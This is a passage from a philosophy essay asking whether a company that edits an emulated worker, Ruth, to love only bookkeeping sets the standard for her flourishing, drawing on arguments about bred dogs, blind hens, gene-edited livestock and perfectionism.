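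Breeders deliberately produced Labradors that enjoy fetching, and the dogs themselves clearly want to fetch. Petersen thinks that fetching is part of a Labrador's well-being, wherever the desire came from. We didn't choose to feel hungry either, and if ends that come from evolution can be our own, it is hard to see why ends that come from a breeder can't be the dog's. Petersen agrees with Torrance that a being with interests needs a function *for itself*, but thinks another intelligence can give it one.

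Unlike a Labrador, however, Ruth had wanted to do something else, since she liked her choir better than her job. Petersen mainly defends building people from scratch, including one who loves doing laundry, and suspects that some objectors are thinking of brainwashing, where the victim already had contrary desires. Ruth had such desires, so editing her looks a good deal like brainwashing. Petersen's defence fits the copied line better, because no worker in it has ever wanted anything but ledgers, though each remembers wanting other things.

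Moosavi distinguishes what caused a trait from what the trait is for. The two match reasonably well in a Labrador, which enjoys what its breeders wanted it to do. They differ in her example of domestic sheep, which have extra wool because farmers wanted it. The wool does nothing for the sheep, which need shearing in summer. A farmer who called the woolliest sheep the best might be right about its price, but the wool would still make the sheep too hot.

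The farmer chose how much wool the sheep would grow, but not how a heavy fleece would affect it in July. The company is in the same position. Suppose it also removed Ruth's sense of tiredness, though her simulated brain still needed rest. Her delight in ledgers might be like the dog's love of fetching, but her lack of tiredness would be like the extra wool.

These cases show that a maker can't set a standard just by declaring it, but they don't rule out setting one by changing the creature itself. A better breeder might produce a sheep that shed its wool every May, and a better engineer might produce a worker with no needs beyond those the job satisfies. Not every product would meet the standard, since a careless maker will leave needs that the job doesn't satisfy. But a company that keeps testing and editing may eventually produce a worker that does meet it, and the sheep example gives no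 reason to deny that.

A maker who builds in a need takes on the duty of meeting it. The sheep will need a shearer even if the price of wool collapses. Petersen accepts a similar duty towards the person who loves laundry. If everybody stopped wearing clothes, we would have to dirty some just for that person to wash. By the same reasoning, the company would owe its workers something to do if it ran out of clients. Invented ledgers might not be enough, because balancing them wouldn't put anybody's accounts in order, whereas washing dirty clothes does get them clean.

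### Interests that come from a function

Basl, in *Machines as Moral Patients We Shouldn't Care About (Yet)*, would give makers somewhat more say than Moosavi does. Basl separates psychological interests, which require attitudes such as liking and disliking, from "teleo interests", which a thing has if its parts work towards ends. Water is good for a maple because the tree's parts work towards survival and reproduction, and natural selection explains why they do. Basl argues that if this is enough to give a maple interests, a machine has them too, because its designer gave its parts ends.

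On this view, it makes no difference that people make machines for their own use. Farmers plant corn for their own use too, but a drought is still bad for the corn after they have abandoned the field. It also doesn't matter that we have to mention the designer's intentions to explain the machine's ends. Basl compares this to a parent who influences a child's choice of career. We might have to mention the parent to explain why the child wants a promotion, but the promotion still benefits the child.

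Basl's claim is conditional, so anyone who denies that maples have interests can deny that machines have them. Some philosophers also object that a function only makes things good relative to an end. Oil is good for keeping an engine running, but it doesn't follow that oil makes the engine better off.

Even if Basl is right, the company gains very little. Ruth would have an interest in bookkeeping because the company designed her for it, just as a toaster has an interest in making toast. Basl thinks that legitimate psychological interests always outweigh interests of this kind. A man who doesn't want children may impair his fertility, although that stops part of his body from doing what it evolved to do. Basl also thinks biologists would be entitled to grow a million trees and destroy them if they could learn something important about the origins of plant life by doing so.

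This ranking also weakens one of the objections to the desire edit. Ruth's unused ability to enjoy friends presumably has an evolved function, but she has no wish to use it, and in the fertility example the man's wish not to have children counts for more than the evolved function. Nobody tampered with that man, though, so the comparison is fair only if a wish, or the lack of one, counts as much when a company is responsible for it.

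### Choosing the comparison group

Since the company profits from a favourable verdict, it might be better to leave the standard to a neutral judge, such as a doctor. Doctors often judge a patient by comparison with other people. Christopher Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, tried to say exactly how this works, in a definition with four parts:

1. **Reference class.** This is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, and specifically an age group of one sex of a species.
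2. **Normal function.** The normal function of a part is what it typically contributes, among members of that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. **Health.** A member of the class is healthy if, whenever the usual occasion for a function arises, the part responsible can do its job at least as well as is typical for the class.
4. **Disease.** A disease is an internal state that leaves at least one part less able to do its job than is typical.

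In Boorse's definition, "typical" is a statistical term, unlike in Thompson's natural histories. A squirrel might catch its tail in a crack and so never reach the road where a car would have hit it. Defence against cars would still not be a function of squirrel tails, because tails don't typically save squirrels this way. Boorse thinks a biologist could apply the whole definition without making any value judgements.

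Health is narrower than flourishing, and Boorse doesn't claim that every disease is bad for the person who has it. But anyone who judges flourishing by comparison also has to choose a reference group, and Ruth belongs to at least three. After the capacity edit, she is unhealthy compared with other humans, because she lacks an ability that helps people survive. Compared with other bookkeeping emulations from the same template, she is typical and therefore healthy. Compared with emulations in general, she might be either, depending on which others are running.

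That last verdict is easy to manipulate. *Learning from disability studies to introduce the role of the individual* quotes Boorse's explanation that a diseased function falls "more than a certain distance below the population mean". Suppose we could score the ability to enjoy being with other people from 0 to 100, and that a hundred unedited emulations each score 60 while Ruth scores 0. The average is 6,000 ÷ 101, or about 59, and Ruth is far below it. If the company then starts 899 copies of her, the average falls to 6,000 ÷ 1,000, or 6. Ruth hasn't changed, but she is now close enough to the average that she would probably no longer count as diseased.

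A defender of the edit might add that Ruth's indifference helps her survive, because it is why the company keeps her running. Boorse answers this sort of argument with the example of Lucrezia Borgia, who supposedly took small doses of arsenic until she could safely eat the dishes she had poisoned for her enemies. Her tolerance made her "the healthiest person at the end of the meal", but Boorse denies that the tolerance was in itself a gain in health. Ruth's indifference might likewise protect her without making her healthier. But this answer helps only if we already know which group's normal functions to judge her by.

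Kingma (2007), in *What is it to be healthy?*, argues that biology can't determine which reference class to use. If we gave very heavy drinkers a reference class of their own, their damaged livers would be typical of the class, and they would count as healthy under Boorse's definition. Boorse can't reject this class on the grounds that its members are ill, because he uses reference classes to define illness.

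Kingma finds that the words "natural", "uniform" and "design" don't separate appropriate classes from groups that share a disease. Diseases occur in nature just as the sexes do. If "natural" means common, then short-sighted people qualify as a class and queen bees don't, although queens should have their own. People with the same genetic syndrome can be very alike, so requiring uniformity doesn't exclude diseases either. Defining "design" by natural selection, the obvious way to avoid a designer, fails too because selection also maintains sickle-cell anaemia.

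These tests do even worse with Ruth. The company's workers could become more common than humans, and they are more uniform than any human group has ever been. They are also the only one of her three groups that somebody literally designed. So all three words, taken at face value, favour the narrowest group, which the company created.

Boorse suggests a more demanding test when he explains why the sexes need separate classes. Blood groups don't need separate classes, because we can say that human blood is typically A, B, AB or O. But the characteristics of each sex occur together and form a coherent design. By this test, the capacity edit probably doesn't put Ruth in a new class, since it changes a few things about her and leaves the rest of her mind working as it did. A more thorough editor could create a new class, but only by building a different sort of mind, which takes much more than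 starting another 899 copies.

Kingma shows what is at stake with the dispute over whether homosexuality is a disease. Boorse's theory implies that it is, because it interferes with typical reproductive function. If we sort people into classes by sexual orientation as well as by age and sex, it counts as healthy. Kingma expects Boorse to reply that his classes are simply the ones that health is about. Boorse has argued similarly elsewhere that choosing wood over concrete for your house is a value judgement, but that "wood" is not an evaluative term. Kingma accepts the reply but says that people who disagreed about whether homosexuality is a disease will now disagree about which concept of health to use, which Boorse's facts can't settle. *Health as a Secondary Property* takes the objection further and asks why we shouldn't sort people by post code or the make of their car.

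Binney (2022), in *Osteoporosis and risk of fracture*, reports Boorse's reply that the objection does not matter because it has no clinical examples. *Reference-Class Problems Are Real* (2024) offers some. To diagnose low bone density in children, doctors compare each child with others by stage of puberty, bone age, body size and muscle mass, as well as by age and sex. They adjust these comparison groups using what they already know about health and disease, and sometimes choose them for practical reasons, such as predicting fractures.

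Practical reasons could also guide the comparison for Ruth. If the company wants to know whether she will keep up with her work, it should compare her with other bookkeeping emulations. If Miriam wants to know what the edit took away, she should compare Ruth with unedited emulations. Both comparisons are legitimate, but neither purpose determines which group sets the standard for how well Ruth is living.

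Foot's theory faces the same choice, though it doesn't rely on averages. Land (2019), in *Function and Goodness in the Work of Philippa Foot*, points out that an organism can belong to several kinds at once, and proposes two reasons for judging it by its species. One is that it belongs to the other kinds only because it belongs to its species. This helps a little with Ruth. She is a bookkeeping emulation only because she is an emulation, so the standard for emulations should take priority over the standard for bookkeeping emulations. But this doesn't establish that she should be judged as a human. The emulation couldn't exist without a human Ruth to scan, but that doesn't make the emulation human.

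Land's other reason is that the right kind must have a point, which for living things means that they can benefit from living as the kind does. Foot noticed that we could group people as foot-wagglers, and even describe how they do it, without there being any such thing as a good foot-waggler. "Bookkeeping emulation" has more of a point, but so far that point is the company's purpose. For the group to set Ruth's standard, someone would have to show that its members benefit from living as they do. A judge who could show that would already know a good deal about what is good for them, and would hardly need to compare Ruth with the group.

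### Whether Ruth can set her own standard

If asked, Ruth would probably say that she has never been happier and that people who pity her have never enjoyed bookkeeping. Most nature-relative accounts treat such a report only as evidence of whether she is flourishing. *Changing Our Nature* (Congdon, 2023) suggests how people's descriptions of their own lives could also affect the standard itself. Congdon accepts Foot's idea that the human life form sets the standard, but argues that the life form has a history, and that new ways of describing human life can change what we need in order to flourish.

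The argument uses Charles Taylor's distinction between describing something and articulating it. Saying that a table has four legs doesn't change the table. But if two friends try to say what their friendship means to them, they may notice things they had missed, and the friendship may mature as a result. An articulation changes its subject, but it must also be faithful to what was already there. You can get it wrong, for example by failing to see that your affection is tinged with jealousy.

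Congdon then argues that goods such as friendship, and wrongs such as humiliation, depend on what we can feel and value, which in turn depends partly on the words and concepts we have. A community with a single word for anger might learn to distinguish resentment, indignation and annoyance, and its members might then feel each more sharply or control it more easily. So new concepts can change some of the conditions of a good life. Congdon's main example is the long struggle against the oppression of women. Terms such as "sexual harassment" and "marital rape" named wrongs that already existed, while new ideas about care and pleasure helped create ways of living well.

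Congdon says that if the human life form lacked certain emotions, the goods that depend on them would go too. The capacity edit takes away some of the emotions that friendship depends on, but one woman's loss of them doesn't change the life form, so this first step doesn't help the company. Congdon adds that people can suffer injustice without feeling anything.

The edit itself isn't an articulation either. Congdon contrasts articulation with research on the microbes that live in our bodies. Scientists have learned to describe these microbes and now hope to alter them, but only an intervention, not the description, can do that. The company likewise intervened directly when it changed Ruth's feelings. Writing a cheerful description of the result doesn't give the company the authority of a new understanding of human life.

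The workers in the copied line might do better on their own account if they talked to each other in slack periods, found words for kinds of absorption that nobody had distinguished before, and enjoyed their work more deeply as a result. This shared effort to understand something real in their lives might well create a new good. Their other standards could shift too. Foot says that promises would matter differently if we could bind each other's wills with a mind-control device, and emulations might have one. None of this would show that the workers had been flourishing before they began to talk.

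The edit produced Ruth's approval of her life. If the engineers had given her a passion for weeding, she would now approve of a life spent weeding. Her approval may be right, but we can't use it to find out whether she is flourishing.

An outside cause isn't enough to discredit Ruth's approval, because then nobody's approval would count. Petersen points out that everybody starts life with desires they didn't choose, and Congdon thinks even our sense of what counts as a virtue comes from our upbringing. A better test is whether Ruth could be wrong about her life and discover that she was.

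After the desire edit, there are facts about herself that she could get wrong. She might say that she needs nobody, and then find herself laughing ten minutes after Miriam arrives. She could correct her account of herself, and if she then still thought her life was a good one, her opinion would deserve some weight.

The capacity edit leaves Ruth much less to discover. When she says she gets nothing from other people's company, she is right, and an afternoon with Miriam would only confirm it. But she is describing the state the engineers left her in, which Moosavi could also learn by examining how her mind works. Her approval adds nothing to that unless she can also ask whether it is good to be like this.

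Ruth may be able to reflect on her built-in desire, since the edit left her intelligence alone. Petersen argues that a person can reflect on even a very strong built-in desire and refuse to act on it, as Gandhi did with hunger. If the person who loves laundry reasoned her way out of that desire, Petersen thinks it would be wrong to make her keep doing laundry. One could test whether Ruth can reflect like this by introducing her to an emulation that a rival firm has edited to love only sorting buttons. If she thinks the button sorter is missing something, she should be able to say why she isn't. A good answer would make her approval more credible. But if the engineers also altered what she finds convincing, her answer would be no more credible than her original approval, and she might be unable to tell.

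Petersen also discusses John Stuart Mill's test, which says that the higher of two pleasures is the one preferred by people who have experienced both. Ruth remembers the choir, but when she loved it she had never felt her present delight in bookkeeping, and after the capacity edit she can no longer enjoy singing in it. Only the desire edit leaves her able to enjoy both. In that case, the company could give her a few months of choir practice and weekends with Miriam alongside her work, and then ask her what she wanted to keep. If she still chose the ledgers alone, that would be much better evidence for the company than anything she says now.

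## The same dispute about animals bred or engineered for farms

Philosophers have been asking since the 1980s whether people may fit a creature to its work, and most of their examples are farm animals. Farms often keep animals in conditions that don't suit them, and people can respond by changing the farm or changing the animal. They can't give a hen a few months outdoors and then ask her what she would like to keep.

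The central figure in this argument is the philosopher Bernard Rollin, who borrowed the word "telos" from Aristotle. An animal's telos is the set of needs and interests that make up its nature, such as the "pigness" of a pig. Rollin uses the idea to criticise modern farming. In a talk summarised in the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Exploring the Moral and Ethical Aspects of Genetically Engineered and Cloned Animals* (2005), he notes that a pig may cover up to a mile a day looking for food, and that chickens don't naturally want to live in battery cages. He argues that if human rights protect human nature, animal laws should protect animal nature. Swedish law, for example, gives cows the right to graze.

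### Respecting a nature and changing it

Rollin accepts some changes to an animal's telos. Suppose geneticists found the genes behind the drive to nest and produced a hen that was happy to lay her eggs in a cage. Rollin sees nothing wrong with this, because the new hen would suffer less than the old one. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) quotes his remark that "telos is not sacred", though he does consider the interests that follow from it sacred.

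The two claims are consistent if telos matters only because of those interests. We owe an ordinary hen a nest only because nesting matters to her, so we don't owe one to a hen without the drive to nest. Similarly, a host owes a vegetarian guest a meal without meat but has no duty to make sure there are vegetarians.

Rollin does limit what engineers may do, with a principle he calls the conservation of welfare. The 1995 version, quoted in Shriver's (2020) *Prioritizing the protection of welfare in gene-edited livestock*, requires that animals genetically engineered for human use be "no worse off, in terms of suffering" after they get the new traits than the parent stock was before. Rollin's (1996) *Bad ethics, good ethics and the genetic engineering of animals in agriculture* recommends it as a moral rule for farm animals. The nesting hen meets this standard, but the Beltsville pigs, which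 carried a gene for human growth hormone, fall far short of it. They grew leaner and faster but had stomach ulcers, heart disease and bad joints.

The principle compares the new animal with its parents, not with an animal living well. If ordinary hens are miserable in cages, a hen that is slightly less miserable satisfies it. The principle also mentions only suffering, so an animal that feels nothing satisfies it. Rollin accepts this. When someone at the workshop asked whether farmers could breed a brainless chicken that was just one big breast, he said yes, if it didn't matter to the animal, and added that it wouldn't really be a chicken.

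Rollin's answer is surprising, because he made the pigness of pigs a moral concern. Hauskeller complains in *Telos* that Rollin uses the idea mostly to find out what makes animals suffer. Sandøe and colleagues agree that he isn't really a perfectionist, because he doesn't think an animal has to realise its species' potential to live well.

In *Research ethics for animal biotechnology*, Paul Thompson (not Michael Thompson, the philosopher who wrote about life forms) finds a second principle in Rollin's first paper on the subject, from 1986. The principle is that biotechnology should make animals less likely to suffer in the settings where people use them. The conservation of welfare only sets a minimum, but this principle gives people a reason to change animals. Applying it is uncontroversial when the change prevents disease, but very controversial when the change makes animals less able to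 suffer from what people do to them.

Rollin defends the contented hen mainly as a fallback, because he would rather change the farms. At the workshop he summed up his view as "Don't lower the river, raise the bridge," saying that it might be easier and wiser to go back to less harsh systems.

### The blind hens

Besides the imaginary nesting hen, philosophers have argued about a real line of hens that a natural mutation makes blind. In 1985, Ali and Cheng reported that these hens did well in commercial conditions. *The effect of 'rc' mutation on the performance of chickens* (Ali, 1983) appears to describe the same experiment. It compared blind and sighted hens over two months in flocks of two sizes, with either 1,000 or 2,000 square centimetres per bird, and repeated each combination. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs and each used about 44 grams less feed a day. They also had better feathers,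 and crowding affected them less.

Sandøe and colleagues report that the blind hens didn't peck out each other's feathers or eat each other, both serious problems in large flocks. The physiological measurements didn't show that either group was more stressed, although Ali thought there was circumstantial evidence in favour of the blind hens. The blind hens' fertility was poor because blind cocks had trouble mating.

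No commercial breeder has taken up the idea, but the hens became a standard example in animal ethics. If only an animal's feelings matter, and blind hens feel better, then breeding them improves on what farms do now. Most people find this repellent. The veterinary scientist John Webster concludes that we have to respect an animal's telos as well as its welfare. But if Rollin is right, a hen bred to be blind has a different telos from a sighted hen, and breeding her doesn't disrespect it, so Webster's principle doesn't rule out the practice.

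Later experiments cast doubt on whether blind hens feel better. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011), in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry*, studied chicks from a different line that is also blind from hatching. The blind chicks weighed less than sighted ones at two, four and six weeks. They pecked at their surroundings less, kept further apart, and were less likely to do things at the same time as the others. They also pecked at the air and walked in circles. But they seemed less stressed when the researchers isolated them.

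Sandøe and colleagues, some of whom worked on that study, also describe an unpublished follow-up. Nearly 30% of the chicks in the blind line died, compared with 4% of the sighted ones. Sighted adults spent 21.2% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 13.6% for hens that lost their sight while growing up and 8.2% for hens blind from hatching. The team concludes that blind hens probably have worse lives than similar sighted hens. They suggest that Ali and Cheng's blind hens seemed to be doing well because the sighted hens in that experiment were attacking each other.

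The newest evidence comes from *The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), which used the same line of chickens as Ali and Cheng. Researchers turned the birds on their backs and timed how long they stayed frozen, a common test of fear. Blind birds were harder to make freeze and generally recovered sooner, and they weighed about as much as sighted birds. But at ten weeks only the blind males still got up sooner, and farmers would keep the females for eggs. The mutation also disrupts a chemical messenger in the brain, so blind birds may freeze less without being less afraid. Collins and colleagues count the circle walking as abnormal, while the 2026 study describes it as exploration that helped blind chicks find their food.

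So the case against blind hens is fairly strong for the lines in the later experiments, but weaker for the line that started the argument. Either way, blindness is a poor match for what the company did to Ruth. Sandøe and colleagues think blind hens probably still need companionship and have trouble getting it, whereas the desire edit takes away Ruth's wish for companionship and leaves her able to enjoy it. The imaginary nesting hen, who doesn't want what she can't have, is a better comparison.

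Sandøe and colleagues also admit that bad results for blind hens don't settle the philosophical question, because some other change might make animals better off. They would accept such a change unless it stood in the way of something better. They compare this exception to a cage with perches and a nest, which may be the least bad system available but still the wrong choice if it delays a good free-range one. If the change doesn't block a better option, they think anyone who objects has to explain why the objection matters more than the animal's welfare.

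### Whether losing a capacity is always bad for the animal

One explanation is that the animal's welfare hasn't improved, because losing certain capacities always makes an animal worse off. A perfectionist could say this about a neutered cat. The cat doesn't know it is missing anything, but it can no longer reproduce, which is an important part of a cat's life.

Gavrell Ortiz (2004), in *Beyond Welfare*, criticises Rollin but rejects this objection, and "always" does seem too strong. In a bare cage, the drive to nest probably causes a hen much more frustration than pleasure, so a hedonist would expect her to be better off without it. If welfare is the satisfaction of preferences, the case for removing the drive is even easier, since nobody can frustrate a preference that doesn't exist. Sandøe and colleagues suspect that this makes preference theories too permissive. On these theories, a hen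 without the drive loses nothing by missing the pleasure she would have taken in nesting.

Hauskeller offers a better version of the objection. He thinks engineers can't change a telos by removing a few genes, because the parts of an organism depend on each other. A hen without the drive to nest still has a body directed towards a life that she can't lead in a cage. He says a caged tiger that no longer minds is perhaps an even sadder sight than one that longs to roam.

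On Hauskeller's account, as on Moosavi's, an animal that engineers only partly rebuild is defective, but it is much less clear what his account implies if they rebuild the whole animal. Hauskeller also admits that only an intuition supports his claim that what an organism's parts are for must be good for it. His evidence is mostly about bodies. He imagines people designed to have no wish for a human life, and says we could still deplore their state because they would have human hands and lips. Ruth has at most simulated hands and lips, so his argument would have to rely on what the rest of her mind is directed towards. It would then imply much the same about her as Moosavi's account does.

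### Integrity and dignity

Some critics say that changing an animal violates its integrity. They see an animal, roughly, as a whole that people can damage even if it never suffers. Michael Fox, whom Hauskeller discusses, treats an animal's telos as inviolable and thinks it is hubris to believe we can improve on it.

Rollin replies that species have no integrity to violate, because they are only "snapshots of a dynamic biological process". Breeders who produce a bulldog that can hardly breathe harm the bulldog, not the species. He doubts that dog owners think people should have left the wolf ancestors of their pets alone. The objection is too broad because it would apply to every breed of dog.

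The blind hens are a difficult case if the objection applies only to changes that take something away, because they never had sight to lose. Sandøe and colleagues say that nobody has altered them in the way that a vet alters a cat. A critic can answer that they lack the wholeness of a normal hen, but must then explain why this matters morally if it makes no difference to the hens or to anyone else. Sandøe and colleagues complain that defenders of integrity hardly try to explain this.

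Gavrell Ortiz also rejects the appeal to integrity and appeals to dignity instead. She argues that respect for an animal's dignity gives us a reason not to engineer it in a way that inhibits functions members of its species can normally perform, even if the change would improve its welfare. Stronger reasons can outweigh this one.

Rollin told the workshop that dignity is an ill-defined concept. That is a fair complaint about the word, but Gavrell Ortiz's rule is clear enough to use. It counts against engineering a hen to be blind but not against making a pig resistant to a virus. It is less clear why dignity should protect the normal functions of the *species*. A hen can't feel insulted, and if she has no use for a function, it isn't obvious that ensuring she has it shows her more respect. Perhaps the disrespect lies in treating the hen as the part of the system that needs fixing. That may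 be a good reason not to engineer her, but it concerns how people should behave, and a hen could live well even if her designers had treated her kind with contempt. Similarly, dignity might give Miriam grounds for objecting to what the company did without showing that Ruth is living badly.

### Wants that fit the cage

Milligan (2022), in *Animal Telos and Preference Adaptation*, compares changing an animal's telos to changing people's preferences so that they accept what they are given. Milligan's example is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, where the state plays recordings to sleeping children so that they grow up content with their place in society. Milligan doesn't conclude that engineering animals is always wrong, and agrees that a pragmatic approach to animal welfare might allow it, but argues that Rollin leaves out some important harms, which we should recognise even when the benefits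 are greater.

For the individual hen, Rollin can answer this objection much as Petersen answers the charge of brainwashing. Huxley's children could have wanted other things, but the hen has never wanted a nest if the engineering worked completely.

The comparison is more troubling when it includes the cages. Suppose a farmer halves the size of the cages and orders hens that are content with half the space, then does the same twice more over the following years. No hen suffers more than her parents did, so every step satisfies the conservation of welfare, but the last hens have an eighth of the original space. This doesn't prove that they are badly off, but it shows that the principle puts no limit on how bad the conditions can get, as long as engineers can produce hens that are content in them.

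People who live with altered animals may also forget what the animals used to be like. Noll (2011), in *Broiler Chickens and a Critique of the Epistemic Foundations of Animal Modification*, retells the animal scientist Temple Grandin's story of finding a dead hen on a farm that bred chickens for faster growth. Half the roosters were killing hens, because the breeding programme had disrupted the courtship behaviour that normally makes a hen receptive. The farmer treated the killing as normal, and Grandin had to ask backyard breeders and a chicken specialist to confirm that it wasn't.

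Noll concludes that people with wide practical experience of chickens should help decide which changes are acceptable. She also asks whether a rule to respect an animal's telos shouldn't at least forbid destroying that telos. Rollin could agree with her about the roosters, since the hens were clearly worse off. But his principle depends on comparing animals with their parent stock, which the farmer had stopped doing.

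### Gene editing for welfare

Rollin wrote his principle with the insertion of new genes in mind. Newer tools such as CRISPR can alter an animal's own genes without adding any, so Shriver rewrites the principle to cover all changes made with genetic technology, except in research. He wants governments to make it law, because a farmer who edited animals for profit at the expense of their welfare could drive more considerate farmers out of business. European regulators already look at part of the problem. According to *New developments in biotechnology applied to animals*, the European Food Safety Authority has considered risks to animals' health and welfare in its scientific opinions since 2004.

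Shriver's version allows offsetting, so engineers may make a change that harms an animal if they also make one that helps it at least as much. For example, a company could combine painfully fast growth with a reduced capacity for pain. Shriver thinks that reducing the capacity to suffer is still speculative, and that it would be hard to be certain the animals were better off.

Most of the edits that researchers have worked on are less dramatic. *Gene editing in livestock* describes cattle born without horns, pigs that don't need to be castrated, and attempts to help both species cope with heat. A perfectionist might object that horns play a part in a cow's social life. But if the farmer was going to remove them anyway, the edit spares her the operation and she loses little by it.

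Some ethicists have tried to explain why these edits seem more acceptable than removing a drive. They define telos as the good activities that members of a species typically pursue and are well equipped to perform. A pig that resists disease can do more of these things. A hen without the drive to nest still doesn't nest, so by this account the edit has done nothing for her that matters. Engineers also have less to gain from a more thorough edit, because a good life still needs a rich mixture of good activities, whatever the animal is built to do. If that applies to minds like Ruth's, spending twelve hours a day on ledgers would be a poor life by any standard. It is hard to say which activities are good in themselves, because members of one species may not see what is good about another's. People can't easily tell what is good about a hen's dust bath, for example.

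Even disease resistance can raise Milligan's worry about conditions, because an edit that is good for a pig in a decent barn might also make such barns less common. The 2026 review *CRISPR mediated PRRS resistant pigs* discusses pigs that resist a serious viral disease of the lungs and reproductive system, and warns against using their resistance as a reason to spend less on ventilation, space or staff.

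Newer edits that prevent disease or spare animals painful procedures have given the two sides something to agree on, but they still disagree about removing an animal's drives, for much the same reasons as before. *Ethics views on animal science and animal production*, a 2020 editorial, notes that many people object to modified animals whether or not the animals have welfare problems. It adds that people agree less about these objections because they depend on wider ideas of a good life.

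### From hens to Ruth

Rollin's reasoning seems at first to support the company. If the only reason people should see their friends is that they want to, Ruth no longer needs Miriam after the edit. The principle of conservation of welfare gives the same result, because the edited Ruth suffers no more than the parent stock, which here is Ruth as she came out of the scanner.

But the blind hens hatched from eggs that were always going to produce blind hens, while Ruth already had a friend and a choir when the company edited her. The workers in the copied line are more like the hens in this respect. A caged hen could also benefit from losing the drive to nest, because the drive makes her miserable. Ruth was reasonably happy, so she had very little suffering for the edit to relieve.

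The company could change that by running an unedited Ruth for twelve hours a day with nobody to talk to. She would soon be wretched, and the company could then present the edit as a kindness. Like the argument for the nesting hen, this defence is weak because somebody chose the conditions. Improving the conditions would also be cheaper for Ruth than for hens. Better housing for hens might make eggs more expensive for everyone, whereas the company would lose a few hours' bookkeeping by letting Ruth see Miriam. Shriver says that people who design both the system and the animal, and still get it wrong, have no excuse. The company designed the office, the hours and a good part of the worker, which makes the edit harder to justify but doesn't settle how well the edited Ruth is living.

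Hens also can't think about whether their lives are good. If a hen has no interest in nesting, that alone may determine what nesting is worth to her. Ruth remembers what she used to care about and could, in principle, ask whether she was right to care about it.

Rollin treats humans differently. At the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology workshop, someone asked whether it would be acceptable to give people who were unhappy with their jobs a gene that made them happy cleaning toilets. Rollin said no, explaining that we have "nonnegotiable" beliefs that human beings are rational and free, while our idea of a cow is much more flexible. Another participant objected that the public's idea of a cow can't be very flexible if people balk at blind hens.

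Rollin can't base his answer on the conservation of welfare, because the happy toilet cleaners would suffer less than before. He also can't base it on telos alone, since he thinks a telos may change. He must think that being rational and free limits what an edit may do to somebody, but at the workshop he supported this only by appealing to what people already believe. It also isn't clear how the limit applies to Ruth, since she can reason as well after the edit as she could before.

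## Whether being a person sets a standard that no edit removes

Rollin gave no real argument for treating rational and free beings differently from hens, but there is one that works even if the edited workers are no longer human. If all beings that can reason, reflect on what they want and choose what to do share a standard of flourishing, the company cannot escape that standard by creating a new kind of being with these abilities.

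### From Aristotle's function argument to a standard for persons

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that a good flute player is one who plays well, and that the good of anything with a function seems to lie in performing that function well. Plants also take in food and grow, and other animals also perceive, so he concludes that the function of a human being is activity that involves reason, and that a good human life consists in doing this well.

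Perfectionists today mostly do without functions but keep the idea that a good life develops the capacities central to our nature. Hurka (2014), in *Five Questions about Normative Ethics*, recalls thinking that Saul Kripke's account of essential properties, the ones a thing can't exist without, could help revive this tradition. According to Gilabert's *Perfectionism and Dignity*, Hurka focuses on certain physical capacities and on theoretical and practical rationality, which are roughly the abilities to work out what is true and what to do. Gwen Bradford looks for characteristic capacities instead of essential ones. According to von Kriegstein, her list includes practical rationality and the will, the ability to carry out a choice by persevering.

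These are still theories about human beings. *Working Hard and Kicking Back* (Kauppinen, 2009) even defines perfectionism by the capacities characteristic of a biological species, so that a dog does well by doing the sort of things that exemplify dogness. David Brink, quoted in *Prudential Perfectionism* (Dorsey, 2024), reads the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green as holding that the important fact about us is that we are responsible agents. We can ask whether we ought to act on a desire, and not only how strong it is. A being of another species could do that too, so on this reading Green's standard doesn't depend on species.

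Someone who thinks that the edited Ruth is living badly can use this idea as follows:

1. A being lives well by exercising well the capacities central to what it is.
2. What is central to Ruth is that she is a person, a being that can reason, reflect on its desires and choose what to do.
3. None of the three edits takes these capacities away.
4. So the standard for persons still applies to Ruth, and it applies to every worker in the copied line.
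5. A person who does nothing but bookkeeping does not exercise these capacities well.
6. So Ruth and the workers are living badly.

The example more or less stipulates (3), since the edits don't change Ruth's intelligence. One of Dorsey's cases makes (2) attractive. He imagines that the Neanderthals never died out and live in the same towns as us, with the same intelligence and command of language, and that almost the only difference between the two species is that they can't interbreed. A species standard implies that what is good for a Neanderthal is fundamentally different from what is good for her human neighbour, which Dorsey finds absurd. A standard for persons avoids this implication. It also applies to Ruth whether or not a brain scan can produce a human being. It doesn't apply to a newborn baby, who is human but can't yet reason.

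Dorsey still isn't satisfied with (2). Ruth is a person, but she is also an emulation, a bookkeeper and a former choir member, and we still need to know why being a person, rather than one of these other things, determines her good. Being a responsible agent might explain why we can blame her for fiddling the books, but not what is good for her. Dorsey proposes that the category that matters is "valuer", a being that can value things for its own sake. A valuer flourishes when its values are coherent (and appropriate, if there are facts about what is appropriate) and it gets what it values. Being a valuer is obviously connected to a person's own good, because it is hard to believe that something could be good for you if you would never find it at all attractive.

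This proposal supports almost all of the company's case. Ruth is still a valuer after the edit, so the same standard applies to her as before. But her values are coherent, and she gets what she values as long as the clients keep coming. Dorsey requires coherence only at a given time, so someone who wanted to be a trombonist at school can become a philosopher without any failure of valuing. Ruth's change from valuing the choir to valuing the ledgers passes the same test, even though an engineer caused it. A critic would have to show that it is inappropriate to value nothing but ledgers, and Dorsey takes no position on whether there are facts about which values are appropriate. So the same standard can apply after the edit without the edited Ruth falling short of it, and the critic's case depends mostly on (5).

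### How much reasoning a good life needs

Bookkeeping exercises reason. To find a missing forty pounds, Ruth has to guess how the error happened, work out what traces it would have left and look for them. A defender of (5) therefore has to say what more a person needs. *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, which defends a view like Green's, acknowledges the worry that an appeal to rational nature is "empty or incomplete", and that worry is serious in Ruth's case.

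In an Oxford lecture, Hurka (2024) gave two measures of what makes some achievements better than others. The first is extent, so a goal is worth more if it takes in more times, places and people. The second is structure, so a goal is worth more if you achieve more other goals as means to it. In Hurka's simplest model, each goal you achieve is worth one unit, plus one for every other goal that serves it. Seven unconnected goals are then worth 7 units. If six of them serve the seventh, the total is 13. If two goals serve each of two others, and all six serve the seventh directly or indirectly, the total is 17.

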